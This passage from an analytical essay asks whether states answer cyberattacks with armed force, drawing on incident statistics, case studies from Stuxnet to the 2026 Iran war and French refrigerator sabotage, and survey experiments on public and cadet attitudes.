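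The dataset contains about 16 operations a year, so a risk of 1.1% per operation would mean an armed reply about once every six years. A record with no armed replies would therefore be compatible with a risk that most governments would find alarming, although the true risk could be far lower.

We assumed that force followed none of the operations. If we counted the campaign against Georgia as one operation that force followed, the limit would rise to about 1.7%.

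The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. Many of the operations involve the same few governments, often the same leaders, and in several cases the same fear of nuclear war. If the United States does not bomb China over one theft of documents, it is unlikely to bomb China over the next. Ten such thefts tell us much less than ten unrelated cases would. A common approximation for the number of truly independent cases is

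*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

where *n* is the number of operations, *m* is the size of each group of related operations and *r* is how strongly outcomes within a group resemble each other, from 0 to 1. Nobody has estimated *r* for armed retaliation. If the operations came in groups of ten and *r* were 0.5, the 272 would be worth only about 49 independent cases, and the limit would rise from 1.1% to about 6%.

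Even an independent sample would tell us only about the kinds of operation it contains. More than half of the 272 were espionage, which states have tolerated for centuries. If none of the 35 degradation operations drew an armed reply, the limit for that group would be about 8%. There are no cases of attacks scoring 7 or more, so the calculation gives no limit for them. If none of EuRepoC's 3,416 incidents had drawn force, the limit would fall below 0.1%, but we would know no more about how states would respond to an attack that killed a thousand people.

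The records also cover only operations that governments chose to carry out, presumably after rejecting some that looked too dangerous. The rarity of armed replies may therefore partly reflect attackers' caution rather than victims' tolerance. An attacker who was less cautious, or who misjudged what a victim would tolerate, could face a much higher risk of an armed reply than past attackers did on average.

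## Crises and wars in which cyber operations met armed force

Unlike incident counts, individual cases can sometimes show why a particular government attacked or held back, especially cases in which hacking and armed force occurred close together. In each of these, the cyber operation may have caused the use of force, replaced it or merely accompanied it.

### Two strikes on hackers

The two best-known uses of force against hackers both happened in armed conflicts that had started for other reasons.

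Junaid Hussain grew up in Birmingham, England, and belonged to a hacking group as a teenager. In 2012 a British court jailed him for six months, partly for publishing personal details of the former prime minister Tony Blair. He later joined Islamic State in Syria. In August 2015 he published a list of about 1,300 American military and government employees and threatened to kill them. A US drone strike killed him in Raqqa about two weeks later.

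By then the United States had been bombing Islamic State in Syria for eleven months, and officials said Hussain had also been recruiting people to carry out attacks in the West. Ardit Ferizi, a Kosovan living in Malaysia, had stolen the names on the list from an American retailer's server and passed them to Hussain. Malaysian police arrested Ferizi, and an American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Both men helped produce the list, but only Hussain had joined an enemy force in a place where no friendly police could arrest him.

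The Israeli strike came during two days of heavy fighting in May 2019, when Palestinian groups fired nearly 700 rockets from Gaza and Israel hit several hundred targets there. On 5 May the Israeli military announced that it had stopped a Hamas cyberattack by technical means and had then bombed the building where the hackers worked. By its own account, then, it didn't need the bombing to stop the attack. It did not say what the attack would have done. In February 2020, between rounds of fighting, Israel found that Hamas was using fake profiles of young women to infect soldiers' phones. That time it said it had taken down the hackers' servers.

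Both armies were already using force, and those existing conflicts explain most of what happened. Hacking helped determine whom they attacked. The strikes are therefore good evidence that an army at war may treat enemy hackers like other enemy fighters, but we can learn little from them about what a hack would provoke in peacetime.

### The United States and Iran in 2019

The American cyber operation against Iran in June 2019 is the optimists' favourite example of a cyber operation replacing force, but the events before and after it make the example less clear. On 13 June explosions damaged two tankers in the Gulf of Oman, and the United States blamed Iran. A week later Iran's Revolutionary Guards, a military force separate from the regular army, shot down an American surveillance drone. Trump approved airstrikes on radars and missile batteries, then cancelled them as out of proportion to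 the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The cyber operation went ahead. Officials later told reporters that it had hit computers that controlled missile launches and wiped a database the Guards used to plan attacks on shipping. An Iranian minister said no American cyberattack had succeeded.

Cyber Command had reportedly been preparing the operation for weeks, so Trump might have ordered it even if he had gone ahead with the airstrikes on Iran. It may still have made cancelling them easier, because he could tell his advisers that Iran had been punished.

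The following months suggest that the death of an American mattered more than whether cyber options were available. In September drones and missiles hit Saudi oil plants. The United States blamed Iran and reportedly responded with another cyber operation. Then, on 27 December, a rocket killed an American contractor in Iraq. Trump presumably still had cyber options, but he ordered air strikes on the militia he held responsible. On 3 January 2020, after a crowd had attacked the US embassy in Baghdad, an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, the general who directed Iran's operations abroad. Five days later Iran fired missiles at bases housing American troops.

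So cyber operations may have replaced force for about six months, while no American had died. After that, the two countries exchanged strikes even though cyber operations were still available.

### Physical damage inside Iran

Stuxnet is harder for pessimists to explain, because it broke machinery in a country the attackers were not openly at war with. According to the journalist David Sanger, President George W. Bush started the programme and President Obama continued it. The code changed the speed of centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant while showing the operators normal readings, and probably ruined about 1,000 centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. Security researchers found the code in June 2010. That November, Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted that malicious software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges.

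If Iran retaliated for Stuxnet, it did so through cyberattacks. From late 2011 to 2013, hackers flooded the websites of dozens of American banks with junk traffic, and US prosecutors later charged seven Iranians who worked for companies linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The attack on Saudi Aramco came in the same period. But the United States was also tightening sanctions on Iran's banks and oil exports, and attacks on banks and an oil company fit retaliation for sanctions at least as well as retaliation for Stuxnet.

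Iran was apparently willing to use violence in those years. In February 2012, attackers planted bombs on Israeli diplomatic cars in India and Georgia. Israel blamed Iran, and the attacks resembled the magnetic bombings that had killed several Iranian nuclear scientists, most recently a month earlier. If Israel was right, Iran responded to the killings with bombs but to the sabotage of its centrifuges with cyber operations. Its leaders may have treated cyber conflict as separate from physical violence, or they may simply have cared more about the scientists' deaths than about the centrifuges.

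Iran may also have held back after Stuxnet because it was weak. An open attack on Israel or the United States could have provoked airstrikes on its nuclear sites, which it most wanted to avoid. The damage was also embarrassing, and it was months old by the time Iran could be sure of its cause.

A 2022 cyberattack that physically damaged an Iranian steelworks is hard to interpret for the same reason. L'Orient Today calls such attacks rare and reports that many experts link the hackers, who call themselves Predatory Sparrow, to Israel. The group said it had acted "with caution, to protect innocent people". Iran is not publicly known to have responded with armed force, but if the hackers did take care not to kill anyone, that made it easier for Iran to hold back.

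Iran has left open the option of responding to a cyberattack by non-cyber means. Crisis Group, an organisation that monitors conflicts, quotes an Iranian diplomatic spokesperson who said that the United States would be the "main suspect" in any future cyberattack unless proven otherwise, and that Iran might use "any means" in response.

### Russia, Ukraine and NATO

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network run by the American company Viasat. Ukraine's armed forces used the network. The Russian government had already decided to invade, so the hack didn't cause the war.

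In October of that year, hackers from Russian military intelligence tripped circuit breakers at a Ukrainian substation while missiles were hitting the country's power grid. The security company Mandiant could not establish whether the two attacks were coordinated. The missiles did far more damage. Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that cyberattacks have caused no escalation in the recent wars involving Russia, Hamas and Israel, and have achieved little more than tactical disruption. This is probably right, but the combatants were already shelling and bombing each other, so a cyberattack could do little to escalate the fighting further.

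Relations between Russia and NATO are a better test, because the two sides have not fought each other openly. The Viasat attack spread to modems elsewhere in Europe, including some that monitored 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, and Western governments responded by publicly blaming Russia. General Paul Nakasone, then head of Cyber Command, confirmed in June 2022 that the United States had also carried out offensive cyber operations, in support of Ukraine. Russia did not respond to them with force against NATO.

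An attack on Poland on 29 December 2025 came closer to endangering civilians. During snowstorms and freezing weather, hackers struck more than 30 wind and solar sites and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. They disabled communications and remote controls, but electricity and heating continued. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, calls the attacks a "significant escalation" from earlier incidents. Investigators linked them to a group connected to Russia, according to Digital Watch's *CERT Polska reports coordinated cyber sabotage targeting Poland’s energy infrastructure*. Poland did not use force. A day without heating in that weather might have killed people, and nobody knows how Poland and its allies would then have responded.

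These cases are weak evidence that cyber operations are especially safe, because NATO governments have also avoided using force against Russia over physical sabotage. Poland blamed Russian intelligence for the fire that destroyed a large Warsaw shopping centre in May 2024 and responded by closing the Russian consulate in Kraków. Russia has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, which alone could explain why neither hacking nor arson has led to war.

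The restraint has also continued as cyber operations have become less secret, even though the Lonergans thought secrecy gave leaders room not to respond. In November 2026 General Sir Rob Magowan, who commands Britain's cyber forces, confirmed that Britain was conducting offensive cyber operations and named Russia, China, Iran and North Korea as the threats it faced. "I wouldn't say we're at war, but we're not at peace either," he said, according to Newsweek's *The secret cyber attack war is coming into the open* (2026). He did not identify specific operations, so a rival could still ignore them. Healey told the magazine that governments probably talk more openly because cyber operations are now a normal part of military activity, but he doubted that such talk deters anyone.

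### The blackout in Caracas

In January 2026 American forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Parts of the city lost power during the raid. The cause is less certain than many accounts imply, because bombs can also cut power and the United States has published no technical account. *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) states that cyber operations caused the blackout. Nextgov/FCW's *How Cyber Command contributed to Operation Epic Fury against Iran* (2026) reports only that Trump had "suggested" American hackers helped cut the power and interfere with air-defence radar.

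If hackers caused the blackout, the United States may not have needed to bomb power stations. The cyber operation would then have replaced one use of force in a raid that was itself an armed attack. Trump had decided on the raid, and the blackout helped the troops carry it out.

### The war on Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. The evidence on the war's cyber operations comes from official statements, anonymous briefings and hackers' boasts, which are not equally reliable.

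General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed American participation on 2 March, saying that Cyber Command and Space Command had been among the "first movers". He said they had disrupted communications and sensors and left Iran unable to see, coordinate or respond effectively. Breaking Defense (2026) noted that he gave no details of what Cyber Command had done, so outside observers cannot judge how much its work contributed.

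Unnamed sources told the *Financial Times*, in a report Uren summarises, that Israel had been watching nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras and had deeply penetrated its mobile phone networks. Israel reportedly used both to confirm that Khamenei was meeting senior officials at his compound, then disrupted phones nearby so that his guards could not receive warnings. The sources had an obvious interest in making Israeli intelligence look formidable, although the strike was clearly well informed.

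Uren also reports that news of the meeting determined when the war began. If so, cyber espionage helped the attackers choose when to attack and perhaps made a surprise attack more attractive, but it did not give them their reason for going to war.

About four hours into the bombing, Iran shut down its internet. The government often does this during unrest, so Uren doubts that it was only a reaction to hacking. But he suggests that successful cyber operations may become useless sooner in a war because they push the victim towards drastic measures. His Israeli sources added that bombs disrupt the daily routines that make surveillance useful. An attacker with good access therefore has reason to use it in the first hours. Healey and Jervis feared that this incentive could push two frightened governments into a war that neither wanted. Nothing public suggests that this happened here. The United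 States and Israel planned their attack, and they had no apparent need to rush it to avoid losing access.

On 4 March, Israel's military said it had also struck a compound in eastern Tehran that housed the cyber headquarters of the Revolutionary Guards. Miller's *Israel says it knocked out Iran’s cyber warfare headquarters* reported that the damage and any casualties were unclear. The compound was an attractive target even without the cyber headquarters, because Israel's list of what it housed, published in Report's *IDF strikes major Iranian security compound in eastern Tehran* (2026), also includes the headquarters of the Guards, their intelligence directorate and the internal security forces.

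A claim about an individual is weaker still. Israel National News' *Commander of Handala hacker group eliminated* (2026) reported in June, citing a Telegram channel affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guards, that Yahya Hosseini Panjaki had commanded the Iranian hacking group Handala and was dead. Even if the report is correct, it doesn't establish that anyone killed him because of the group's hacking.

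On 1 March, Iranian drones hit data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power to other organisations. Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" two data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby blast had damaged a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). The damage is well established because Amazon confirmed it. Iran's motive is less certain, although Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* says that Iran confirmed it had deliberately targeted the company. The bombing that began the day before is enough to explain why Iran was using force at all.

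Iranian hackers did much less in the early weeks of the war than many analysts had expected. The group Handala wiped data at Stryker, an American medical technology company, and disrupted medical supplies. *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, judged such attacks unlikely to change the course of the war. Iranian groups claimed many other attacks, including the theft of 50,000 emails from an Israeli researcher, but the title of AFP's *'Digital fog of war' around Iranian cyberattacks* (2026) reflects how hard it was to see what was really happening.

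In an article for the Modern War Institute, Aybars Tuncdogan of King's College London compares Iran's cyber operations against the United States and Israel to distinguish restraint from inability. Iran had good reason to avoid a spectacular cyberattack on the United States, because the war was unpopular with Americans and deaths at home might have increased support for it. But restraint can't explain why Iranian hackers achieved so little against Israel. The two countries were already firing missiles at each other, so a cyberattack would seldom have been an escalation. Tuncdogan concludes that Iran mostly lacked access prepared in advance, while the United States and Israel had spent years building theirs. The comparison is useful, though Israel's defences may also have been better than America's.

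### American water and French supermarkets

Later in the year, hackers blamed on Iran hit civilian targets far from the fighting.

On 26 and 27 July, hackers attacked the control equipment of more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. They shut down one town's water plant, and the town kept its supply only because it had a water tower, according to Stengle and Tucker (2026), in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*. Investigators' preliminary view was that Iranian hackers were probably responsible. Washington Examiner's *Officials say Iran was likely behind cyberattack targeting Minnesota water systems* (2026) adds that the security company Tenable saw similarities to CyberAv3ngers, a supposed activist group that the US government considers a front for Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but did not name a culprit.

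ABC News' *Trump blames Minnesota governor, not Iran, for cyberattacks* (2026) reported that Trump held the state's Democratic governor responsible. The United States was already at war with Iran and almost certainly had the means to retaliate. It may have done so in secret, but Trump publicly passed up a reason to retaliate. Blaming the governor would have been much harder if a missile had stopped a water plant.

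The French case involved more damage and a firmer accusation. On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers got into refrigeration systems at about 700 French shops and changed the defrosting settings so that the equipment heated up. The shops lost large amounts of food, and at least 15 fires broke out. Newsweek puts the damage at tens of millions of euros. The hackers also moderately disrupted several small hydroelectric plants. French officials called the sabotage unprecedented in its scale and aggressiveness, and their published account mentions no deaths. That may be partly luck, since someone who starts fires from another country can't control who is near them.

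Four weeks later, a joint report by France's cybersecurity agency, its military cyber command and two intelligence services accused Shahid Kaveh, a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Martin (2026), in *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires*, describes the public evidence as traces of Farsi text, the hackers' tools, and infrastructure they had used to scout other industrial equipment. American agencies had already identified the unit as the group behind CyberAv3ngers.

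France's attribution to Iran looks probable, but it remains one government's judgement. Hackers can plant foreign text to mislead investigators, so the tools and infrastructure are stronger evidence. Several French services agree on the attribution, which supports it, though they may all have relied on the same data, and outsiders can't check most of it. Iran called the accusation "baseless and biased".

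ABC News' *What to know about 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on refrigerators in France* (2026) says France blamed two units of the Guards. But in Martin's more detailed account, France linked only Shahid Kaveh to the refrigerator attacks and blamed the second unit for earlier operations, such as defacing the website of the satirical newspaper *Charlie Hebdo*. A second wave in early November hit more than 100 sites across Europe, including three belonging to France's national blood service. The French report does not cover that wave, and Newsweek says it is unclear whether the same hackers were behind it.

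France's response so far has been diplomatic and judicial. It summoned the Iranian ambassador, and prosecutors requested international arrest warrants for three men. The foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, asked the European Union for sanctions and expected ministers to approve them on 14 December (Ammon News, *France expects EU sanctions on Iran in December over fridge hack*). He also spoke of measures that France would "not discuss publicly". *France summons Iran envoy over supermarket fridge hack, warns of response* (John Irish, Reuters, 2026) reported that these could include cyber operations.

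France's restraint is notable because it goes further than any other government in saying that economic damage can amount to an armed attack. Fifteen fires and tens of millions of euros in damage might have supported that argument. But Poland was similarly restrained after the shopping centre fire, which did not involve a cyber operation, so the French government may have been avoiding a war over sabotage of any kind. The four weeks it took to name a culprit probably also made restraint easier, because by then the fires were out and the shops had cleared away the spoiled food.

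### The cases compared

An existing armed conflict predicts force against hackers better than physical damage does. Hussain's list and the failed Hamas attack caused no physical damage, yet each led to a strike, while no known armed response followed the damage to Iranian centrifuges or French refrigerators. Power matters as well, since both strikes came from the much stronger side. But France is also far stronger than Iran, and it did not respond with force. These are a few famous cases, several involving Iran, and in none did a cyber operation alone kill many people.

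| Case | Armed conflict already under way? | Balance of power | Physical damage from the cyber operation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junaid Hussain, 2015 | Yes | United States far stronger than Islamic State | None known | US drone killed him, partly for recruiting attackers |
| Hamas cyber unit, 2019 | Yes | Israel far stronger | None; Israel said it had stopped the attack | Israel bombed the hackers' building |
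| US operation against Iran, June 2019 | No, but an acute crisis | United States far stronger | None known | No known armed reply to the operation |
| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | No open war, but covert violence | United States and Israel stronger than Iran | About 1,000 centrifuges | Possibly cyberattacks on banks and an oil company |
| Iranian steelworks, 2022 | No open war, but covert violence | Israel, the suspected attacker, stronger | Damaged machinery | No known armed reply |
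| Viasat, 2022 | Yes in Ukraine; no between Russia and NATO | Nuclear weapons on both the Russian and NATO sides | Disabled modems | Western governments publicly blamed Russia |
| Polish energy sites, 2025 | No | Russia stronger than Poland alone, but Poland is in NATO | Disabled control equipment; supply continued | No armed reply |
| Caracas, January 2026 | The cyber operation was part of a raid | United States far stronger | Power cut, probably with a cyber contribution | None separate from the response to the raid |
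| Opening of the war on Iran, 2026 | The cyber operations were part of the attack | United States and Israel stronger | Disrupted communications and sensors | Iran used missiles and drones in response to the whole attack |
| Minnesota water systems, 2026 | Yes | United States far stronger than Iran, the suspected attacker | One water plant shut down | Trump blamed the state's governor |
| French refrigerators, 2026 | Not between France and Iran | France stronger and nuclear-armed | At least 15 fires and large food losses | Ambassador summoned, arrest warrants and a request for EU sanctions |

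## Whether people treat cyberattacks as less deserving of armed retaliation

Past cases don't show whether victims refrained from armed retaliation because the attacks were cyberattacks or only because they did little harm. Survey researchers can separate the two explanations by describing hypothetical attacks that differ only in method and asking people how they would respond.

### The power plant experiment

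Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, and Jacquelyn Schneider published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2019. They recruited almost 1,100 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do short tasks. Each respondent read one of nine versions of a story about an attack on a US power plant. The versions, which Schneider sets out in *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, paired each means of attack (code, conventional weapons or a nuclear weapon) with each effect (economic damage, deaths or radioactive fallout). Kreps and Schneider then measured support for retaliatory airstrikes.

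Kreps and Schneider report in an article for Good Authority that when an attack killed thousands of Americans, 42% of respondents would have retaliated with airstrikes for a cyberattack, 55% for a conventional attack and 62% for a nuclear one. Support was therefore 13 percentage points, or about a quarter, lower for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack that killed the same number of people. If Kreps and Schneider divided their respondents evenly, only about 120 people read each version, and the margin of error on the 13-point gap is about 12 points either way. The gap is probably real, since they found the same reluctance to retaliate for cyberattacks in the experiment as a whole, but it could be much smaller or larger.

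Kreps and Schneider kept the damage the same across the attacks they compared. If they had compared a hack that cost a billion dollars with a bombing that killed a thousand people, lower support for retaliation after the hack might have reflected only the smaller harm, and it would then have disappeared once a hack killed a thousand people. If there is a firebreak, some people who would support airstrikes after a bombing would not support them after an equally deadly hack. Kreps and Schneider found such people, but the restraint they offer is limited, because 42% support is still substantial backing for a president who wants to go to war.

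The scenarios described the same number of deaths, but respondents may have pictured the attacks very differently. Kreps and Schneider suggest that Americans may be unable to imagine a cyberattack on the scale of 9/11. They may also assume that the culprit would be harder to identify, or that people would die days later, after the power or water had failed. Or cyberattacks may simply frighten people less than bombs and bullets. Which explanation is right affects how people would respond to a real attack. If they can't imagine a cyberattack that kills many people, the first one would change that. If they are assuming hidden culprits and slow deaths, they might react quite differently to a fast attack that the attacker openly claimed. Only a lasting difference in how people feel about cyberattacks and bombs would restrain them after an attack of that kind.

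Marks (2019) reported in *The Cybersecurity 202*, a Washington Post newsletter, that respondents were often unwilling to endorse even digital retaliation for a cyberattack that did as much damage as a conventional attack. Their reluctance to support airstrikes therefore seems to reflect a general feeling that cyberattacks deserve a milder response, more than an objection to answering them with physical force.

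Other surveys suggest that people judge attacks partly by category. Lauren Sukin, a political scientist at Oxford, asked Americans about military strikes with different weapons. Expected civilian casualties influenced their answers most. But even when casualties and effectiveness were the same, respondents preferred cyberattacks to conventional strikes, and conventional strikes to cluster munitions. So people also seem to object less to cyberattacks than to conventional strikes when their own side is the attacker.

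A poll about a real hack gives similar but weaker evidence. In 2020 Americans learned that Russian spies had got into government networks through software made by SolarWinds. According to The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*, 42% of Americans wanted to respond with a cyber or physical attack, and another 42% preferred sanctions. More than two thirds wanted to attack in response to a hypothetical "physical, in-person attack" in which Russian-backed intruders stole large amounts of personal data. However, that wording suggests violence, and the stolen data differed, so the poll doesn't isolate the effect of the method as Kreps and Schneider's experiment does.

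### Deaths, damage and secrecy

In *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (2023), Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave did almost the reverse of Kreps and Schneider. They ran a conjoint experiment in which every attack was a cyberattack, and randomly varied the harm, attacker, motive and target to estimate how much each one mattered. They found that Americans generally preferred to answer a cyberattack with another cyberattack, but became more willing to escalate as deaths and economic damage mounted. Americans also wanted harsher retaliation against states and terrorist groups than against individual hackers.

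Inkstick's *Ladder Theory* quotes the conclusion that there is "no bright line between a severe and a less-severe attack". Billions of dollars in damage drew about the same retaliation as several deaths. The public may be less cautious on this point than most governments, which have avoided saying whether purely economic harm could justify force.

This is consistent with Kreps and Schneider, because support for force can rise with the death toll after both kinds of attack and still be lower, at any given toll, after a cyberattack. But a very deadly cyberattack could produce more support for airstrikes than a less deadly bombing would. Kreps and Das had already found in *Warring from the virtual to the real* (2017) that deaths from a cyberattack were an important factor in support for airstrikes. Agreement between Republicans and Democrats about who was responsible also increased that support.

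*Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (Shandler, Gross and colleagues, 2021) gives a stronger reason to doubt that the firebreak would survive a deadly attack. The study took place in October 2018 with 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Participants watched professionally made television news reports, except for a control group that watched nothing. The researchers told viewers that the reports were authentic and revealed afterwards that they were not. In one report, a cyberattack derailed a train, killing seven passengers and critically injuring ten. In another, terrorists did the same by conventional means. Two more reports described the theft of tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards, again by cyber or conventional means.

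On a scale from 1 to 6, support for retaliation was about 0.4 points lower after the cyber theft than after the conventional attack on the train. But it was as high after the deadly cyberattack as after the deadly conventional one. Shandler and colleagues call this a "lethality threshold". They think people see cyberattacks as less deserving of retaliation only when nobody dies.

That seems to contradict Kreps and Schneider, whose respondents treated a cyberattack as less deserving of retaliation even when it had killed thousands. But Kreps and Schneider asked about airstrikes, while Shandler and colleagues averaged support for missile strikes and cyber strikes. Their viewers may have wanted equally strong retaliation in both cases, but with more of it carried out by cyber strikes after the cyberattack. Nationality may matter as well. Kreps and Schneider surveyed only Americans, while the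 differences in the train experiment came mainly from Israel and Britain. The Americans in that experiment wanted roughly the same retaliation whichever report they had watched, which counts against the view that Americans treat cyberattacks as a separate category.

Shandler and colleagues also tried to explain why people wanted retaliation. Viewers became more anxious and angrier after all four reports, but only anger helped to explain their support for strikes, raising it by about 0.1 points after both kinds of attack. This estimate depends on a comparison with the control group, who watched no report but supported retaliation as strongly as people who had watched the train crash. Shandler and colleagues ran a follow-up with 737 people and found that, without a report, respondents imagined an attack with many deaths. That is a reasonable explanation, but it makes the estimate for anger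 hard to interpret, because the control group was also reacting to an attack.

Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) think secrecy affects support for retaliation more than the method of attack or the harm it does. In *Responding to Uncertainty*, their respondents read about cyber or physical attacks that varied in how much harm they did and in how quickly and confidently the victim identified the culprit. Slow or uncertain identification reduced support for retaliation after both kinds of attack. The amount of harm made no clear difference, because support was high at every level.

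This gives the Lonergans' argument about secrecy some experimental support. It also suggests that part of the firebreak may be a reaction to secrecy, if Kreps and Schneider's respondents assumed that nobody could be sure who had hacked the power plant.

Hedgecock and Sukin's result about harm is harder to accept, because Leal and Musgrave, Kreps and Das, and Shandler and colleagues all found that deaths mattered. Support in Hedgecock and Sukin's experiment may already have been so high that more harm could not raise it much further.

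### What West Point cadets chose

Hedgecock and Sukin later turned from uncertainty to deniability. An attack is deniable when political conditions let the attacker disown it, even if it is known who carried it out. For example, hardly anyone doubted that the soldiers without insignia who appeared in Ukraine in 2014 were Russian, but Russia could still deny it. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock 2026) surveyed 735 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, most of them in their last two years before becoming officers.

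The cadets read that attackers had crossed into Somalia and fought American forces in a coastal city, causing four US military and eight Somali civilian casualties. The story randomly varied whether the attackers used a cyberattack or an armed attack, and whether they were the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor. Each cadet then chose one response. They could choose a physical attack, a cyberattack or sanctions, each against either a state or insurgents, or they could choose a public denunciation or no action.

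Sukin and Hedgecock counted a response as escalation if it moved from cyber to physical means, or from targeting insurgents to targeting the state behind them. They counted it as de-escalation if the cadet moved only in the opposite direction or chose something milder.

| Attack the cadets read about | De-escalated | Responded at the same level | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 26.1% | 33.2% | 40.7% |
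| Physical attack | 43.0% | 52.0% | 5.0% |
| By the Iranian army | 51.2% | 35.3% | 13.5% |
| By insurgents | 26.1% | 46.4% | 27.5% |

Cadets were therefore eight times as likely to escalate after a cyberattack as after a physical attack. Much of this difference, which seems to count against a firebreak, comes from how escalation was defined. If the United States shoots two of the attackers after a cyberattack that hurts twelve people, the shooting counts as escalation, but it would count as a response at the same level if the attackers had used guns. Cadets who read about a physical attack by the Iranian army couldn't escalate at all, because no option ranked higher than a physical attack on a state.

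Sukin and Hedgecock acknowledge that there is less room to escalate from the top of the ladder, but they think this is also true of real conflicts. They also show that the cadets were not choosing at random. If they had been, 43% would have escalated after a cyberattack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, but 54% did. After a physical attack by the same insurgents, 29% would have escalated by chance, but only 9% did.

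Still, the same data contain evidence for a firebreak. Cadets were about 32 percentage points more likely to choose a cyber response after a cyberattack than after a physical attack with identical casualties. They were only about 6 points more likely to choose a military response of any kind, a difference that could be due to chance. Together, these figures imply that cadets were about 27 points less likely to choose physical force after a cyberattack.

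The two findings are compatible. About 33 in every 100 cadets chose physical force after a cyberattack, so about 60 must have done so after a physical attack. By Sukin and Hedgecock's definition, all of the 33 were escalating, but very few of the 60 were. A cyberattack can therefore make escalation more common and armed force less common, because it is a lower level of attack, which leaves more room to escalate. Sukin and Hedgecock think the preference for responding in kind falls short of a true firebreak, because a third of the cadets chose physical force anyway. That is a fair objection to the claim that cyber conflict always stays within networks, but it doesn't count against a firebreak in the weaker sense of a reluctance to answer cyberattacks with armed force.

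Deniability also made the responses less intense. A physical attack on a state, the most severe option, was about 8 percentage points less common after a cyberattack. The attacker's identity mattered more. When the Iranian army had attacked, 27% of cadets wanted to attack Iran physically, but only 7% did when the attackers were insurgents known to have Iran's support. Cadets in that group preferred to hit the insurgents. Doubt about Iran's role can't explain much of the drop, since 71% of them thought the insurgents' ties to Iran were strong.

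In their written explanations, the cadets most often used words related to "proportional", and many wanted to punish the attackers without starting a larger conflict. One who preferred a cyber response wrote that "A physical attack might escalate the conflict too much". Only a few worried about proving Iran's involvement to the rest of the world. So the cadets' restraint seems to have come mostly from fear of what the enemy would do next. It would probably weaken against an enemy that couldn't retaliate.

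The experiment gives less support to the theory that cyber operations serve as off-ramps, since only 12% of cadets chose a cyber response to a physical attack. *Cyber conflict & domestic audience costs* (Shandler 2026) gives the theory more support. It found that the public accepts even a brief, inconsequential cyberattack as fulfilling a leader's threat to use force. The two results are compatible because people may accept a cyber response they would not have chosen themselves, and a president looking for a way out of a crisis needs only their acceptance.

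The experiment may overstate how often officers would answer a typical cyberattack with force. The hackers in the cadets' scenario had crossed a border, which hackers seldom need to do, and this put them within reach of American soldiers. Shooting at hackers in a nearby city is much easier than bombing an office in another country. The scenario also didn't explain how a cyberattack had caused casualties, and some cadets may have found that hard to believe.

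### From respondents to leaders

Nobody in these experiments had the power to start a war. The cadets come closest. Sukin and Hedgecock argue that the response to a small attack like the one in Somalia would begin with officers in the field, though junior officers don't decide whether to bomb Iran. Earlier research found that cadets, like officers, are more hawkish than civilians, so their reluctance to use physical force after a cyberattack is fairly strong evidence that the firebreak doesn't just reflect civilians' greater reluctance to use force.

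There is some evidence that leaders take public opinion into account when considering the use of force. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites experiments by Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo on members of the Israeli parliament, who were more willing to use force when the public favoured it because they feared the political consequences of defying voters. Such politicians would find it easier to hold back if the public saw cyberattacks as less deserving of airstrikes.

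Yet governments have often been more restrained than their publics. *Top NATO allies believe cyberattacks on hospitals are an act of war* (2026) reports a POLITICO poll in which majorities across the United States, Canada, France, Germany and Britain agreed that a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals or power grids is an act of war. In Canada, 73% agreed. It is easier to call something an act of war than to respond with force, and the question did not mention the risk of retaliation. Even so, these governments have not treated the sabotage of the past few years as war, and their restraint can't be due only to voters who think cyberattacks are not acts of war.

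More generally, *Wargames as Data* (2023) points out that people tend to answer surveys according to their ideals instead of how they would really behave, and that a short questionnaire leaves out the enemy's reaction. That omission is one reason researchers also use wargames.

People who read a paragraph about thousands of deaths are also unlikely to feel much of the anger that real deaths would cause. This alone doesn't mean that the firebreak is an illusion, because respondents who read about a bombing were equally calm. The gap between the two would shrink only if questionnaires understated anger about cyberattacks more than anger about bombings. They may well do so, because most adults have seen footage of bombed buildings and can imagine what the paragraph leaves out, but they have seen no such images of a mass killing by hackers. When the train experiment provided images, support for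 retaliation was no lower after deadly cyberattacks than after deadly conventional attacks, although the mixed measure of retaliation makes it unclear why. On the other hand, many deaths from a real cyberattack might happen out of sight, in hospitals and cold homes over several weeks, and cause less anger than one visible bombing.

### How long the reluctance would last

Even if a firebreak exists, it may be only a convention that people learn from what governments do and could unlearn. *Thresholds in Cyberspace* (Schneider, 2019) lists several things that strengthen such a boundary, including clear definitions, treaties that punish violators, and a long precedent, such as the decades in which no state has used a nuclear weapon. The boundary between cyberattacks and armed force has some precedent, because victims have so rarely replied with force, but little else to strengthen it. Schneider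 considers the strength of the boundary highly uncertain and can't say where a violent cyberattack would fall on the escalation ladder.

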